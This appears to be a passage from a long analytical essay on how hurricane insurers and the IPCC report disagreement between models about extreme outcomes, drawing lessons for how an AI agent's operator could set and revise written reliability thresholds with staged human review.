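The frequency of the most severe storms is the hardest to estimate. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) lists three Category 5 landfalls in Florida in about 125 years. With so few events, the 95% confidence interval for the true frequency runs from about once in 200 years to once in 14.

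### How far the vendors disagree

Dietz and Niehörster cite a 2014 report by Mao in which estimates of the insured loss from a 1-in-250-year Florida hurricane ranged from $54 billion to $151 billion. The three leading vendors disagreed about the average loss and the width of the range around it.

A more recent comparison comes from the Texas Windstorm Insurance Association (TWIA), which insures about 293,000 structures on the Texas coast. For TWIA's *Estimated Aggregate Annual Losses* (2026), analysts ran four vendors' models on the same policies. The table shows the results in billions of dollars, assuming storms occur at their long-term average rate.

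| Return period | Verisk | RMS | Impact Forecasting | Cotality | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.98 | 1.75 | 1.46 | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| 50 years | 4.65 | 3.86 | 3.35 | 3.24 | 1.44 |
| 250 years | 12.25 | 10.53 | 9.17 | 8.72 | 1.40 |
| 1,000 years | 21.89 | 20.22 | 15.45 | 13.94 | 1.57 |
| Average annual loss | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 1.57 |

The spread is much narrower than Mao's, but the portfolios are different, so this doesn't show that the vendors have come to agree.

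The models' dollar estimates differ as much for the average year as for the 1-in-1,000-year loss, but their probabilities differ more in the tail. Cotality's model gives a 2% annual chance of a loss above $3.24 billion, and interpolating between Verisk's results gives about 3%. For a loss above $13.9 billion, the figures are 0.1% and about 0.3%, so the ratio between them is twice as large. A reliability threshold is a limit on a probability, so anyone setting one should compare candidate models by their probabilities.

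### Thirteen models behind one forecast

A single vendor's estimate can itself be an average of conflicting models. The vendor RMS, now part of Moody's, forecasts how many hurricanes will reach land over the next five years. *The Version 17.0 RMS North Atlantic Hurricane Update* (Waters, 2018) describes this forecast as a weighted average of 13 statistical models.

RMS starts with two models. One predicts landfalls directly from past landfalls, and the other predicts how many storms will form in the Atlantic, then estimates the share that will reach the US coast. RMS makes a second version of each that includes sea temperatures in the Indian and Pacific oceans. It then adds two variants of each of the four, for a total of 12. A thirteenth model assumes that hurricanes occur at their long-term average rate.

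The two variants rest on incompatible explanations of why the 1970s and 1980s had few hurricanes, and neither explanation supports an average of the two forecasts. "Shift" models assume that the quiet period was part of a natural cycle and could return. "Active baseline" models forecast more hurricanes because they assume that the quiet period was caused by cooling from particles in the atmosphere, mostly from volcanoes, and is unlikely to return.

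RMS weights the 13 models by how well they would have predicted hurricane activity in successive five-year periods over the past 50 years, but it hasn't published the scoring rule. A good score for ordinary five-year periods doesn't show that a model is right about extreme ones, just as a good fit to METR's hour-long tasks is little evidence that a model is right about one-minute tasks.

Building the ensemble around rival explanations is still good practice, because it makes clear what the scientists disagree about. But a user who receives only the average can't see how much the forecast depends on what caused the quiet decades. Separate forecasts from the shift and active baseline models would show this.

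### The 2011 revision

In February 2011, RMS released version 11 of its US hurricane model. Insurance Journal's *P/C Insurers Cautious About Adopting New RMS Hurricane Model* (2011) reported that insurers' estimated losses rose by 20% to 100%, and by more for some concentrated portfolios. Some estimates for Texas doubled. RMS had raised the model's inland wind speeds and made its buildings easier to damage, partly because Hurricane Ike had torn off roofs at lower wind speeds than engineers expected.

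Other vendors had also studied Ike but reached different conclusions. AIR's revision the previous summer had lowered estimated residential losses by up to 10% and raised estimated commercial losses by 10% to 20%. EQECAT expected its next version to reduce estimated risk slightly or moderately. An insurer that used only RMS could therefore see its estimated losses double while a competitor's barely changed.

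Michael Kerner of the insurer Zurich complained that the company had essentially the same portfolio as the day before. The objection is weak, since new evidence can change an estimate even if the buildings stay the same. Kerner made a stronger point that Zurich couldn't ignore the model, because rating agencies might use it to judge the company. Standard & Poor's had already put 17 catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster occurs, on negative watch. According to RMS, another agency, A.M. Best, seemed more interested in how insurers planned to manage the risk than in the new figures.

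The revision also appears to have raised the price of reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy. Rates for large US property portfolios rose by at least 10% in June and July. An executive at Munich Re's American business told PropertyCasualty360 that version 11 was a significant cause, although heavy catastrophe losses and weak investment returns also pushed rates up that year.

Karen Clark, who founded the first catastrophe modelling company in 1987, blamed the disruption on the practice of giving single estimates of the largest probable loss instead of ranges. Insurers had pulled out of Cape Cod after an earlier revision, and the newer models suggested that the area might be worth reconsidering. Clark was running a rival consultancy, which now has its own hurricane model, but her criticism is sound, because a range that included other vendors' estimates would have shown users that the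 RMS figure could change substantially.

Ryan Ogaard of RMS told critics that the company couldn't tone down its findings just because they were hard to deal with. That is a good reason to publish a large revision, but it doesn't justify publishing the old or new estimate without a range.

Users can now better judge what a revision has changed. *Moody's releases Version 25 of North Atlantic Hurricane Models for insurance applications* (Mixides, 2025) reports that the Florida Commission accepted version 25 of RMS's hurricane model in June 2025. TWIA publishes each model's results beside those from the previous year. Impact Forecasting's model stayed the same, and its estimate of the 1-in-50-year loss rose by 8.7% as TWIA insured more property. RMS's estimate rose by only 3.3% and Cotality's fell by 0.2%, which suggests their revisions offset much of the growth. An AI evaluator could likewise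 judge the effect of a revision by keeping one test or failure model unchanged whenever it revises the others.

### Blending losses or probabilities

Insurers that use several models usually combine them. *Catastrophe Model Blending* (Calder, Couper and Lo, 2013) distinguishes two methods. Severity blending averages the models' losses for the same return period, while frequency blending averages their probabilities for the same loss.

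The two methods can differ greatly in the tail. Suppose that the probability of exceeding a loss falls tenfold with every extra $10 billion in model A and with every extra $20 billion in model B. With equal weights, the losses in billions of dollars are:

| Return period | Model A | Model B | Severity blend | Frequency blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 | 20 | 15 | 15.3 |
| 100 years | 20 | 40 | 30 | 34.1 |
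| 1,000 years | 30 | 60 | 45 | 54.0 |

The severity blend is always halfway between the models. The frequency blend moves towards model B in the tail, because B accounts for nearly all the probability of a very large loss. When the curves have other shapes, the frequency blend can give lower losses than the severity blend, as Dietz and Niehörster found for 15 models of Florida hurricanes.

An operator of the illustrative agent faces the same choice. At 99.9% reliability, the agent's horizon is 2.9 seconds on the log-logistic curve and 0.7 seconds on the Weibull. Averaging these horizons gives 1.8 seconds, but the two curves' average failure rate on tasks of that length is 0.13%, above the 0.1% limit. If the threshold is a failure rate, the operator should average the failure rates instead, which gives a horizon of about 1.25 seconds.

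Calder and colleagues prefer frequency blending because it keeps the individual simulated storms, so an insurer can see which of its portfolios the same storm would damage. Severity blending produces a loss figure that doesn't correspond to any particular set of storms.

Practitioners disagree about whether blending models reduces uncertainty. Guy Carpenter, a reinsurance broker, argues in *Managing Catastrophe Model Uncertainty, Issues and Challenges* that vendors' independent errors partly cancel, and illustrates this with a blend whose uncertainty band is slightly narrower than either model's. The Association of British Insurers warned in its December 2011 good practice guide that a simple blend could *increase* uncertainty and give a false sense of security, according to an article in PropertyCasualty360. The article sides with modelling companies, which benefit when a client commits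 to one model, but the warning is fair. Guy Carpenter itself accepts that using several models can't overcome the limits of the historical data they share.

### Charging for ambiguity

Insurers also charge more when the models disagree. Dietz and Niehörster describe experiments in which insurance professionals consistently quoted higher prices when they had no precise probability of loss. In one experiment, conflicting precise estimates raised prices more than a vague estimate that everyone accepted. In practice, many actuaries start from the expected loss and add a rough margin, such as 25%. A customer or regulator who sees only the final price can't tell how much of it is due to disagreement between models.

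Dietz and Niehörster calculate the extra charge explicitly. If an insurer has no other contracts, its premium is

$$\text{premium} = \bar L + yZ$$

where $\bar L$ is the expected loss averaged over the models, $Z$ is the capital the insurer holds to survive a bad year, and $y$ is the annual cost of that capital. Caution affects only $Z$. The insurer sets it with the pessimism-weighted rule, using the highest and lowest probabilities of ruin that any model gives.

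They applied this formula to about five million Florida homes, assuming a 10% cost of capital and enough capital to cover a 1-in-200-year loss. The expected loss was $3.8 billion. The premium was $11.3 billion with equal weight on the highest and lowest probabilities, and $13.6 billion with all the weight on the highest. A board could discuss whether the extra caution was worth the $2.3 billion difference.

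Both kinds of blend gave a premium below $11.3 billion, and the frequency blend's premium was lower than those of 12 of the 15 individual models. Dietz and Niehörster conclude that blending can imply little aversion to ambiguity, or even a preference for it. The result is partly due to one model that was much more pessimistic than the rest. Without it, the severity blend gave $10.11 billion, slightly above the equal-weight premium of $10.07 billion, but the frequency blend still gave only $9.3 billion. Giving half the weight to a single outlier is a cautious choice, so a blend that gives a lower figure isn't necessarily reckless. But an insurer that blends its models may have added no margin for their disagreement.

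### Choosing a house view

A company that compares several models still needs a single set of estimates, which insurers call a house view, for its decisions. Calder and colleagues recommend that the company validate each model, find independent evidence for the weight it gives each one, and have a governance committee approve the result.

TWIA's records show how much judgement this involves. A committee template from TWIA left blank spaces for the four models' weights. It also asked members to choose between near-term and long-term storm frequencies, and to decide whether to include the cost of handling claims. The board then gave 20% each to the highest and lowest results and 30% to each of the middle two, as Artemis' *TWIA Board approve new catastrophe model weights, 2026 PML expected $4bn* (2025) reported. For the 1-in-50-year loss in billions of dollars, this gives

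$$0.2(4.653) + 0.3(3.864) + 0.3(3.351) + 0.2(3.242) = 3.744$$

TWIA added 15% for handling claims and arrived at $4.305 billion. Near-term storm frequencies would have raised the total to about $4.62 billion.

Weighting by rank means the board does not have to decide which vendor is best. However, a model gets less weight when its results differ from the others', even if it is right.

The previous year's choice of weights had a larger effect. TWIA (2025) gave Impact Forecasting a weight of 50% and RMS and CoreLogic (now Cotality) 25% each, and left out Verisk, whose estimate was the highest. The resulting 1-in-100-year loss was $6.227 billion after expenses. The rank weights adopted for 2026 would have given about $6.84 billion.

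The biggest change came from the Texas legislature, which lowered TWIA's minimum funding from a 1-in-100-year loss to a 1-in-50-year loss (TWIA, 2026). With the 2026 models and weights, the old standard would have required about $7.07 billion, so the new one reduced the requirement by about $2.8 billion. The choice of standard mattered more than the choice of model, because the highest and lowest models differ by about $1.4 billion at the 1-in-50-year level, or $1.6 billion with the 15% for handling claims.

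### Losses the models leave out

A blend of models can't include a disaster that every model excludes. Before the 2011 Tohoku earthquake, for example, the scientific consensus was that the Japan Trench couldn't produce an earthquake that large.

Insurers often add a percentage to modelled losses to account for minor omissions. The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund's *2026 Ratemaking Formula Report* (2026) recommends adding 5%, mainly for types of cover that the models don't include, such as guaranteed replacement cost. The fund, which reimburses insurers for part of their hurricane losses, describes this figure as a judgement. A percentage is reasonable for small, routine omissions, but 5% would cover little of the loss from a catastrophe that the models leave out.

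Scenarios are better for larger omissions. A company assumes a particular disaster has happened and works out whether it would survive. Guy Carpenter notes that the realism of an invented scenario is hard to judge, while a historical event is realistic by definition. But the company can learn that an event would ruin it without knowing the event's probability. An AI operator could ask what would happen if every copy of an agent deleted the wrong records on the same day, even if none of its candidate models of failure includes such an event.

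### What regulators require

Texas has the most informative disclosure rule of those considered here. TWIA must give the state's insurance commissioner each model's name, version and separate result, along with the property insured, the assumptions, the weights and any later adjustments. Readers can therefore recalculate the final figure and find errors more easily. For example, *Texas Windstorm Insurance Association 2026 Catastrophe Year Disclosure to the Commissioner* (2026) at one point calls the blended $3.744 billion a 1-in-100-year loss, but the separate results show that it is a 1-in-50-year loss.

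Florida's fund discloses less. For 2026 it combined six models, weighting them 5%, 15%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% from the lowest average loss to the highest. It publishes the weights and the combined loss distribution, but the vendors consider their individual results confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far apart the models are or how much the small weights on the extremes affect the combined result. Florida Senate bill *SB 1448* (2026) proposed averaging the results of all the models that the state accepts. Equal weights would leave less room for discretion, but outsiders still couldn't see the spread unless the fund also published the separate results.

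The Florida fund designed its weighted curve only for the range of losses the fund covers, and warns that changes in the weights may affect estimates above that range more strongly. It also publishes an equally weighted curve, which may be more stable for those larger losses. AI evaluators could likewise state the shortest tasks or lowest failure rates for which they consider their estimates usable.

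The Florida Commission decides which models insurers may use to justify their rates. Its 2025 standards require vendors to explain their probability distributions, compare simulated hurricane frequencies with historical counts, and analyse sensitivity and uncertainty. If a vendor adjusts the frequencies for climate change, it must report them with and without the adjustment. The commission can examine trade secrets in closed meetings, so its experts see much more than the public does.

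But acceptance only shows that a model meets the standards. The commission accepts models from all four vendors in TWIA's comparison for use in Florida, and the vendors' Texas estimates still differ by 40% or more. The commission also depends on having the right experts, and in November 2025 five of its 12 seats were vacant, including those for statistics and meteorology, although a separate professional team covers both fields.

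In the European Union, the Solvency II directive requires insurers to hold enough capital for a 1-in-200-year loss. Insurers that calculate this with their own models must validate them and document when they don't work well. These duties also apply to models bought from a vendor. Amendments that apply from January 2027 add climate-change scenarios to insurers' assessments of their own risks. Much of the detail goes to supervisors, who can question it, but customers may never see how much the models disagreed.

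### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Insurers can tolerate disagreement because they can charge for risk, spread it and hold capital against it. TWIA planned to have $2.28 billion of reinsurance for the 2026 season in addition to $2 billion from other sources. If its estimate is too low, the loss is mainly financial, and it can revise the estimate the following year. An AI agent's operator can also set money aside, but money can't undo a leak of medical records, and the people harmed may never have agreed to the risk.

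The risk of AI failure is also harder to spread. A hurricane in Texas doesn't make an earthquake in Japan more likely, so a reinsurer can cover both and expect that it will rarely pay for both in the same year. Copies of one AI model share its flaws, so an insurer that covered thousands of companies using it would have spread very little risk.

AI operators can collect more data far more easily than hurricane modellers can. Nobody can run another century of hurricanes, but the illustrative operator could run 2,000 different one-minute tasks in a day or two if it had a reliable way to score them. An operator who reports that models disagree about failure rates of around 1% should therefore explain why more testing hasn't settled the question. But for failures as rare as one in a billion, the operator is in much the same position as the hurricane insurer.

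## How climate assessors report disagreement in the tail

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, writes for governments and engineers who make their own decisions. It has to describe disagreement between models clearly enough for these readers to use, whereas an insurer can cover the disagreement by charging more. Sea-level rise has been an especially hard case because the models disagree most about the largest rises.

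### Likelihood and confidence

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales for describing uncertainty. The likelihood scale assigns fixed probability ranges to certain terms. "Very likely" means 90% to 100%, "likely" means 66% to 100%, "unlikely" means 0% to 33%, and "exceptionally unlikely" means 0% to 1%.

A "likely" range can leave up to a third of the probability outside it. If that third is split evenly, the true value has about a one in six chance of being above the top of the range. This is acceptable in a description of what scientists expect, but far too risky for someone designing a coastal power station.

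The confidence scale runs from very low to very high. Authors choose a level by judging the quality of the evidence and how well its sources agree. Confidence isn't a probability. Anyone can say with very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but a forecast of 50% made out of ignorance deserves very little confidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

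The assessors' rules also limit what authors may claim. When the processes are poorly known, authors should describe the evidence and give no number. When they can give a range, they should add a probability if possible and otherwise a level of confidence. A probability for an event requires high or very high confidence. Under these rules, the operator of the illustrative agent could report a failure rate of 0.91% to 1.48% for one-minute tasks, but couldn't give the probability that the true rate lies in that range.

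Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both*, notes that the IPCC had not updated its confidence and likelihood scales since 2010, despite complaints that authors applied them inconsistently and that the distinctions between them were unclear.

### Giving a model range a weaker label

If climate models share an error, they can agree closely and all be wrong. The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report (2013) allowed for this by weakening the label on its ranges. It called the middle 90% of the model results "likely", although such a range would normally be "very likely". The report had checked the models on a related quantity, the warming reached when steadily rising carbon dioxide has doubled. For that quantity, the middle 90% of the model results matched a range that the report, using several kinds of evidence, rated only "likely".

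The change of label makes a large difference in the tail. For the highest-emission scenario, the 2013 projection for 2100 was a rise of 0.71 metres (range 0.49 to 0.95). If this is a 90% range, the chance of a rise above 0.95 metres is 5%. If it is a 66% range, that chance is 17%, and the level with a 5% chance of being exceeded is about 1.12 metres, assuming a bell-shaped curve.

A cautious AI evaluator could likewise present METR's 95% intervals as "likely" ranges, because the intervals leave out uncertainty about the form of the curve.

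Using a weaker label works only if the structural error is moderate and roughly the same size everywhere. The illustrative agent's two curves nearly coincide for one-hour tasks but not for one-minute tasks, so no single adjustment suits both. A weaker label also can't make up for a process that every model leaves out, which was the main problem with ice sheets.

### The disputed ice-sheet processes

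Most of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet rests on ground below sea level, and floating ice shelves hold it back. If warming destroys the shelves, two processes could speed up ice loss. In marine ice sheet instability, the edge of the ice retreats over ground that slopes down inland, exposing thicker ice that flows out faster. In marine ice cliff instability, the loss of a shelf exposes a cliff too tall to support its own weight, and each collapse exposes another tall cliff.

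For its Sixth Assessment Report (2021), the IPCC couldn't agree on how probable a rapid ice-sheet collapse was. Scientists understood the processes poorly and had few observations for testing the models. The results were also highly sensitive to uncertain parameters and boundary conditions, such as the shape of the ground under the ice. Only one of the Antarctic models used in the report included ice-cliff instability. Under the highest emissions, projections based on that model gave a sea-level rise of 9.5 to 16.2 metres by 2300, while the other methods gave 1.7 to 6.3 metres. Because these ranges don't overlap, their average would have depended almost entirely on how each was weighted.

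The assessors therefore reported two ranges. For the main one, they combined the Antarctic results from two large comparisons of ice-sheet models in a probability box, or p-box. At each percentile, a p-box spans the lowest estimate to the highest. The "likely" range runs from the lower of the two 17th percentiles to the higher of the two 83rd percentiles, so each set of results gives at least a 66% probability that the true value is inside. The assessors had medium confidence in this range.

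They then made a wider p-box by adding the ice-cliff model and a structured expert judgement study, in which researchers formally collect and combine specialists' probability estimates. They had low confidence in the result. The table shows sea-level rise by 2100 under the highest-emission scenario, in metres above the 1995 to 2014 average.

| Ice-sheet projections used | Confidence | Central estimate | 17th to 83rd percentile |
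|---|---|---|---|
| Model comparisons | Medium | 0.77 | 0.63 to 1.01 ("likely") |
| Model with ice-cliff instability | Low | 0.99 | 0.82 to 1.19 |
| Expert judgement | Low | 1.00 | 0.70 to 1.60 |
| All of these in one p-box | Low | 0.88 | 0.63 to 1.60 |

The assessors attached no likelihood word to the 0.63 to 1.60 metre range. They also gave no "very likely" range, because the processes in which they had low confidence could add substantially to the total.

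The summary for policymakers shows the top of the wider range as a dashed curve labelled a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline", meaning an account of how such an outcome could come about. In this storyline, strong warming breaks up the ice shelves early, both instabilities spread around Antarctica, and Greenland loses ice faster than projected. The IPCC explains in a caption to a later version of the chart that the curve isn't part of a likely range. RealClimate's *Sea level in the IPCC 6th assessment report (AR6)* quotes the accompanying warning that a rise "approaching 2 m by 2100" can't be ruled out.

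The size of the disagreement depends on emissions and on the date. In a low-emission scenario, the top of the range for sea-level rise by 2100 is 0.62 metres based on model comparisons and 0.79 metres based on expert judgement. By 2150 under the highest emissions, the likely range tops out at 1.88 metres and the low-confidence range at 4.82 metres. As with the illustrative agent's curves, the estimates diverge more the further the models extrapolate.

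### How earlier reports lost the tail

Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, reviewed how the IPCC had presented sea-level risks since 1990. In its first three assessments, the IPCC described a large Antarctic contribution this century as "unlikely", of "low" likelihood and "very unlikely", respectively, and left rapid ice loss out of its projection tables. Kopp and colleagues conclude that the IPCC had treated a poorly understood risk as an improbable one.

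After surprising observations of ice loss, the Fourth Assessment Report (2007) declined to judge how likely different amounts of sea-level rise were. It published a range from models that excluded future rapid changes in ice flow. It also estimated that faster flow could add up to 0.17 metres, but didn't include this in the totals. Some observers called the refusal courageous, while others expected readers to misunderstand what the range covered.

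In 2013 the IPCC returned to likely ranges, with the caveat that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could raise sea level by up to several tenths of a metre more. Kopp and colleagues looked at five regional assessments that used these figures and had no IPCC author to help interpret them. Four treated the likely range as having a 90% probability and one used the standard 66% to 100%. None used the figure of about 66% that the sea-level authors had intended. Four of the five tried to allow for additional Antarctic ice loss, but only one cited the IPCC's caveat as the reason.

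The IPCC was partly to blame, because it had changed the meaning of "likely". The word meant about 66% in the 2013 sea-level chapter, exactly 66% in a 2019 special report on the oceans, and at least 66% again in 2021.

Planners simplified the projections further. California's 2017 assessment gave several percentiles and an extreme scenario, H++, to which it assigned no probability. The state's 2018 guidance drew boxes around particular columns of the projection table and recommended the 83rd percentile for decisions with low risk aversion and H++ for those with extremely high risk aversion. Maryland's assessors put the better-supported projections in their main table and described the ice-cliff results only in the text, because they feared that a second table would make the two sets of results seem equally reliable. New Jersey's panel combined several distributions and reported levels with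 a "<17% chance" of being exceeded.

In their review, Kopp and colleagues favour the 2021 report's approach. The report defines "likely", puts the low-confidence range in the same tables and charts as the main one, and advises people with little tolerance for risk to look above the likely range. It also shows when the sea might reach a given level, such as one metre, which suits a planner who knows the height at which a defence fails. Their endorsement isn't independent, because several of them, including Kopp, also wrote the 2021 chapter. They accept that nobody has yet shown that the new approach leads to better decisions.

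### How readers interpret the words

Experiments show that ordinary readers also misjudge the likelihood words. Budescu, Por and Broomell (2012), in *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, asked people what probabilities IPCC sentences conveyed. Their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC's definitions. Printing the numerical range beside each word brought the answers closer to those definitions, and a later study in 24 countries found the same pattern.

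The severity of an outcome can change how people interpret words like "unlikely", according to research that Mastrandrea and colleagues cite. Readers may therefore infer a different probability when "unlikely" describes a deleted database than when it describes a formatting error.

The public and the regional assessors made opposite mistakes. People who take "very likely" to mean something closer to 50% underestimate how sure the scientists are, while assessors who treat a 66% range as a 90% range underestimate the chance of an extreme result. Printing the number next to the word should reduce both errors.

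### What newer research changes

*The potential of Marine Ice Cliff Instability for Amundsen Sea glaciers revisited* (2026) weakens the case for rapid ice-cliff collapse. Sun and Gudmundsson put a published rule for cliff collapse into a detailed model of West Antarctic glaciers and removed the ice shelves. Tall cliffs at the fronts of fast-flowing glaciers retreated at first, but the ice soon spread and became lower, which reversed the retreat. In slow-flowing areas where cliffs are already over 80 metres high, the rule predicted a retreat that isn't happening. This is good evidence against applying the rule directly under current conditions, but it doesn't rule out cliff collapse in a much warmer climate.

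CPOM's *How satellite altimetry is improving projections of Antarctic ice loss* (2026) describes a study projecting that Thwaites Glacier will be losing 180 to 200 billion tons of ice a year by 2067, almost as much as all of Antarctica loses now. ICCI's *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026) summarises a Royal Society journal paper warning that models may underestimate future sea-level rise because they can't adequately represent some processes.

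The new results might not change the IPCC's low-confidence range for 2100. Its upper end of 1.60 metres comes from expert judgement, and the ice-cliff model reaches only 1.19 metres. For 2150, removing the ice-cliff model would lower the upper end from 4.82 to 2.94 metres. The experts may have had cliff collapse in mind when they gave their estimates, though, so a new survey could produce lower figures for both years.

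The IPCC's Seventh Assessment Report will be the first with a chapter on tail risks. *Chapter Outlines of the Working Group I Contribution* (IPCC, 2026) lists the chapter's topics as abrupt changes, tipping points and "low-likelihood high impact events". Third World Network reports that, while negotiating the outline, governments disputed both the treatment of tipping points and the word "storyline". The IPCC (2026) invited experts to review the first draft between August and October. As of November 2025, governments hadn't agreed on when the finished reports were due, according to Table.Media's *IPCC* (2025).

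### Whether low-confidence outcomes should have probabilities

The IPCC may stop using the term "low-likelihood", which it applies both to outcomes with a low probability and to outcomes whose probability is not well known. At a workshop in Paris in November 2025, described in the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026), climate scientists objected that the term wrongly suggests that the IPCC has assessed the probability and found it to be low. They proposed the term "high impact potential" for events with severe consequences whose probability is not well known. The proposal reflects the participants' views, not IPCC policy.

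The argument against giving a probability is that readers would mistake it for knowledge. In the IPCC's early assessments, "very unlikely" gave planners a reason to ignore a risk that scientists didn't understand. The 2021 report said that the chance of a larger rise couldn't be robustly quantified.

Comparing costs and benefits requires a probability for each outcome, so some analysts include the extreme case. *Modeling the Sea-Level Change from U.S. Vehicle Emissions* (2026) uses a probabilistic model with a simple module for the disputed Antarctic processes, and warns that its projections should fall on the higher side of probable ranges. The result is easy to use, but the probability it assigns to extreme outcomes depends on how the modellers built and calibrated that module.

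It is often better to give a bound on a probability than a precise figure or no figure at all. In the 2013 report, assessors judged it "very unlikely", meaning a probability of at most 10%, that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually cause more than 6°C of warming. They gave this statement medium confidence. Assessors who want more confidence can choose a looser bound.

An operator can also work out how probable the extreme case would have to be to change the decision. With equal weights on the two curves, the illustrative agent's average failure rate exceeds the 1.25% limit if the flat stretch described earlier has a probability of more than about 1%. The operator then only has to judge whether the probability is above 1%, which is easier than estimating it. This method fails if the harm has no upper limit, because even a tiny probability could then determine the decision, as the dismal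 theorem shows.

### A sample reliability statement

The IPCC's methods suggest what an AI developer or operator could publish. For the illustrative agent, a statement might read:

> The evaluation team assessed version 3 of the agent on updates to customer records that take a skilled person about one minute. A failure is any update that differs from the one requested, even if someone could undo it. The estimated failure rate is 0.91% using a log-logistic curve and 1.48% using a Weibull curve, which fit the agent's results at 91 minutes and 10 hours equally well. Confidence in this range is low because the team has no results on one-minute tasks, and the team gives no probability that the true rate is inside it. The operator's limit is 1.25%, which the agent meets on tasks of up to 94 seconds if the log-logistic curve is right and up to 45 seconds if the Weibull curve is right. The failure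 rate on one-minute tasks could also be about 6%, if the agent finds two-minute tasks as hard as 30-minute tasks. It would then meet the limit only on tasks of up to about six seconds. The team can't estimate the probability of this case, but with equal weights on the two curves, a probability above about 1% would make full review cheaper than unattended use. An error in the human timings or the scoring program could affect all these figures. The team will replace this statement after testing the agent on 5,800 different one-minute tasks, or when the developer changes the model.

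The extreme case appears beside the main estimate because regional assessors seem to have overlooked the caveat in the 2013 report. The task lengths are adapted from the IPCC's method of showing when the sea will reach a given level. They also give the operator the option of leaving only the shortest tasks unattended.

The statement reports failures because success rates of 99.09% and 98.52% look almost the same, although the second agent would fail 1.6 times as often as the first. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest stating a risk both ways, as the chance of success and the chance of failure, when the wording could affect how people interpret it.

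They also warn that experts tend to underestimate structural uncertainty and that groups can become overconfident as their members converge on one view. They suggest that members write down their own estimates before discussing them. An evaluation team could do the same and record the evidence behind each judgement in what the IPCC calls a traceable account.

### Limits of the comparison

Unlike IPCC authors, a developer that assesses its own agent is selling what it assesses. It benefits from a favourable result, and terms such as "medium confidence" leave room for optimism. The IPCC limits this by using authors from many institutions and several rounds of outside review. An AI company could copy the IPCC's terms without adopting any of these checks.

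Agreement among analysts is also weaker evidence about AI agents than about ice sheets. Ice-sheet modellers start from known physics, so similar results from independent groups support their projections. The log-logistic and the Weibull are only formulas that happen to fit. Analysts have mostly compared them using METR's data, so ten analysts who prefer the same curve after studying the same tasks provide little more evidence than one.

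A storyline for an AI agent is harder to construct for the same reason. Glaciologists can describe how an ice sheet would collapse step by step and look for early signs. The 6% case comes from a pattern in one set of benchmark tasks, and nobody knows whether that pattern holds for updating customer records. Reports of real incidents may be a better source of storylines because they show what went wrong and in what order.

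Deploying an agent is easier to reverse than building a sea wall. A city that builds its wall too low may have to live with it for decades, whereas an operator can withdraw an agent within minutes of noticing a problem. Low confidence is therefore a weaker objection to a small trial of an agent than to a low sea wall, provided that the agent can't do irreversible damage before someone stops it.

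## Writing the threshold and revising it as evidence arrives

Once a reliability statement describes how often an agent might fail, the operator uses a written threshold to set how much the agent may do unchecked, what evidence would widen that permission and what evidence would end it. The operator should write the threshold before collecting more results, because someone who already knows which limit the agent can meet can easily find reasons to choose it.

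### A threshold for the illustrative agent

The document has to define failure precisely enough for two scorers to agree, and state the type, length and yearly number of tasks it covers. It should list every candidate model, who proposed it and what it predicts, so that readers can tell if an inconvenient one is missing. It also has to state the decision rule and why it was chosen, the permitted level of autonomy, and the events that suspend permission. If the illustrative agent makes a million one-minute updates to customer records a year, its threshold could read as follows.

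| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Version 3 of the agent, with its present instructions and tools |
| Failure | Any update that differs from the one requested, even if someone could undo it |
| Work covered | Updates that take a skilled person about one minute, up to a million a year |
| Limit | 1.25%, because a review costs 1 unit and an uncaught failure costs 80 |
| Candidate models | Log-logistic and Weibull, from the evaluation team; a flat stretch between two and 30 minutes, from an outside assessor |
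| Result under each | 0.91% (meets the limit), 1.48% (fails), about 6% (fails) |
| Decision rule | No unattended use until a direct test supports it, because a mistake would cost 185,000 units a year under the Weibull and 3.8 million under the flat stretch |
| Autonomy now | Full review |
| Evidence that settles it | Widen once the number of reviewed tasks reaches 800 plus 94 for each failure. Refuse if it is ever at or below 94 for each failure minus 450 |
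| Next level | Unattended use, except for a random 5% of updates that a person checks before they take effect |
| Suspension | Return to full review after any change to the model, instructions or tools, any deletion of a record, any action outside the customer database, or 14 failures in a sample of 500 |
| Owner and expiry | The head of risk, who must renew or withdraw the permission within 12 months |

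If the agent deletes even one record, it is suspended, however good its average performance. This follows Rabanser and colleagues, who treat any deterioration in their safety metrics as a hard constraint. The sampling rule covers ordinary mistakes. A 5% sample yields 100 batches of 500 in a year. If the agent fails 0.91% of the time, there is a 2% or 3% chance that any batch that year will reach 14 failures. If its failure rate rises to 3%, each batch has about a 64% chance of reaching 14.

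### Staged permission

An operator can deploy a system before anyone can tell the models of rare failure apart. It can cap the amount of work at risk, collect the data that best separate the models, and then widen or withdraw permission to deploy depending on the results.

The cap depends on the loss the operator can accept. Let $L$ be that loss, beyond what full review would have cost, and let $p_{\max}$ be the highest failure rate that any supported model predicts. With review cost $c$ and harm $H$ as before, the number of unattended tasks should be at most

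$$N = \frac{L}{p_{\max}H - c}$$

An operator who can accept a loss of 10,000 units could run about 54,000 tasks unattended if the Weibull model were the worst case, but only about 2,600 if the failure rate could be as high as 6%.

Reviewing real work is a cheap way to learn about the agent because the review also prevents the failures it finds. With equal weights on the two curves, unattended use costs 0.955 units per task and review costs 1, so reviewing 2,300 real tasks costs only about 104 units more than leaving them unattended. A separate benchmark of 2,300 tasks would cost 2,300 units if a person scored each task for 1 unit.

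Many staged schemes include a middle stage in which the agent acts first and a person checks everything afterwards. This would be a poor choice for the illustrative agent, because the operator would still pay 1 unit per review and would also bear any harm done before the reviewer noticed. Later review makes sense when speed is valuable or when people can reverse most mistakes quickly. Both conditions hold to some extent in the best-documented recent case.

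### Utah's prescribing pilot

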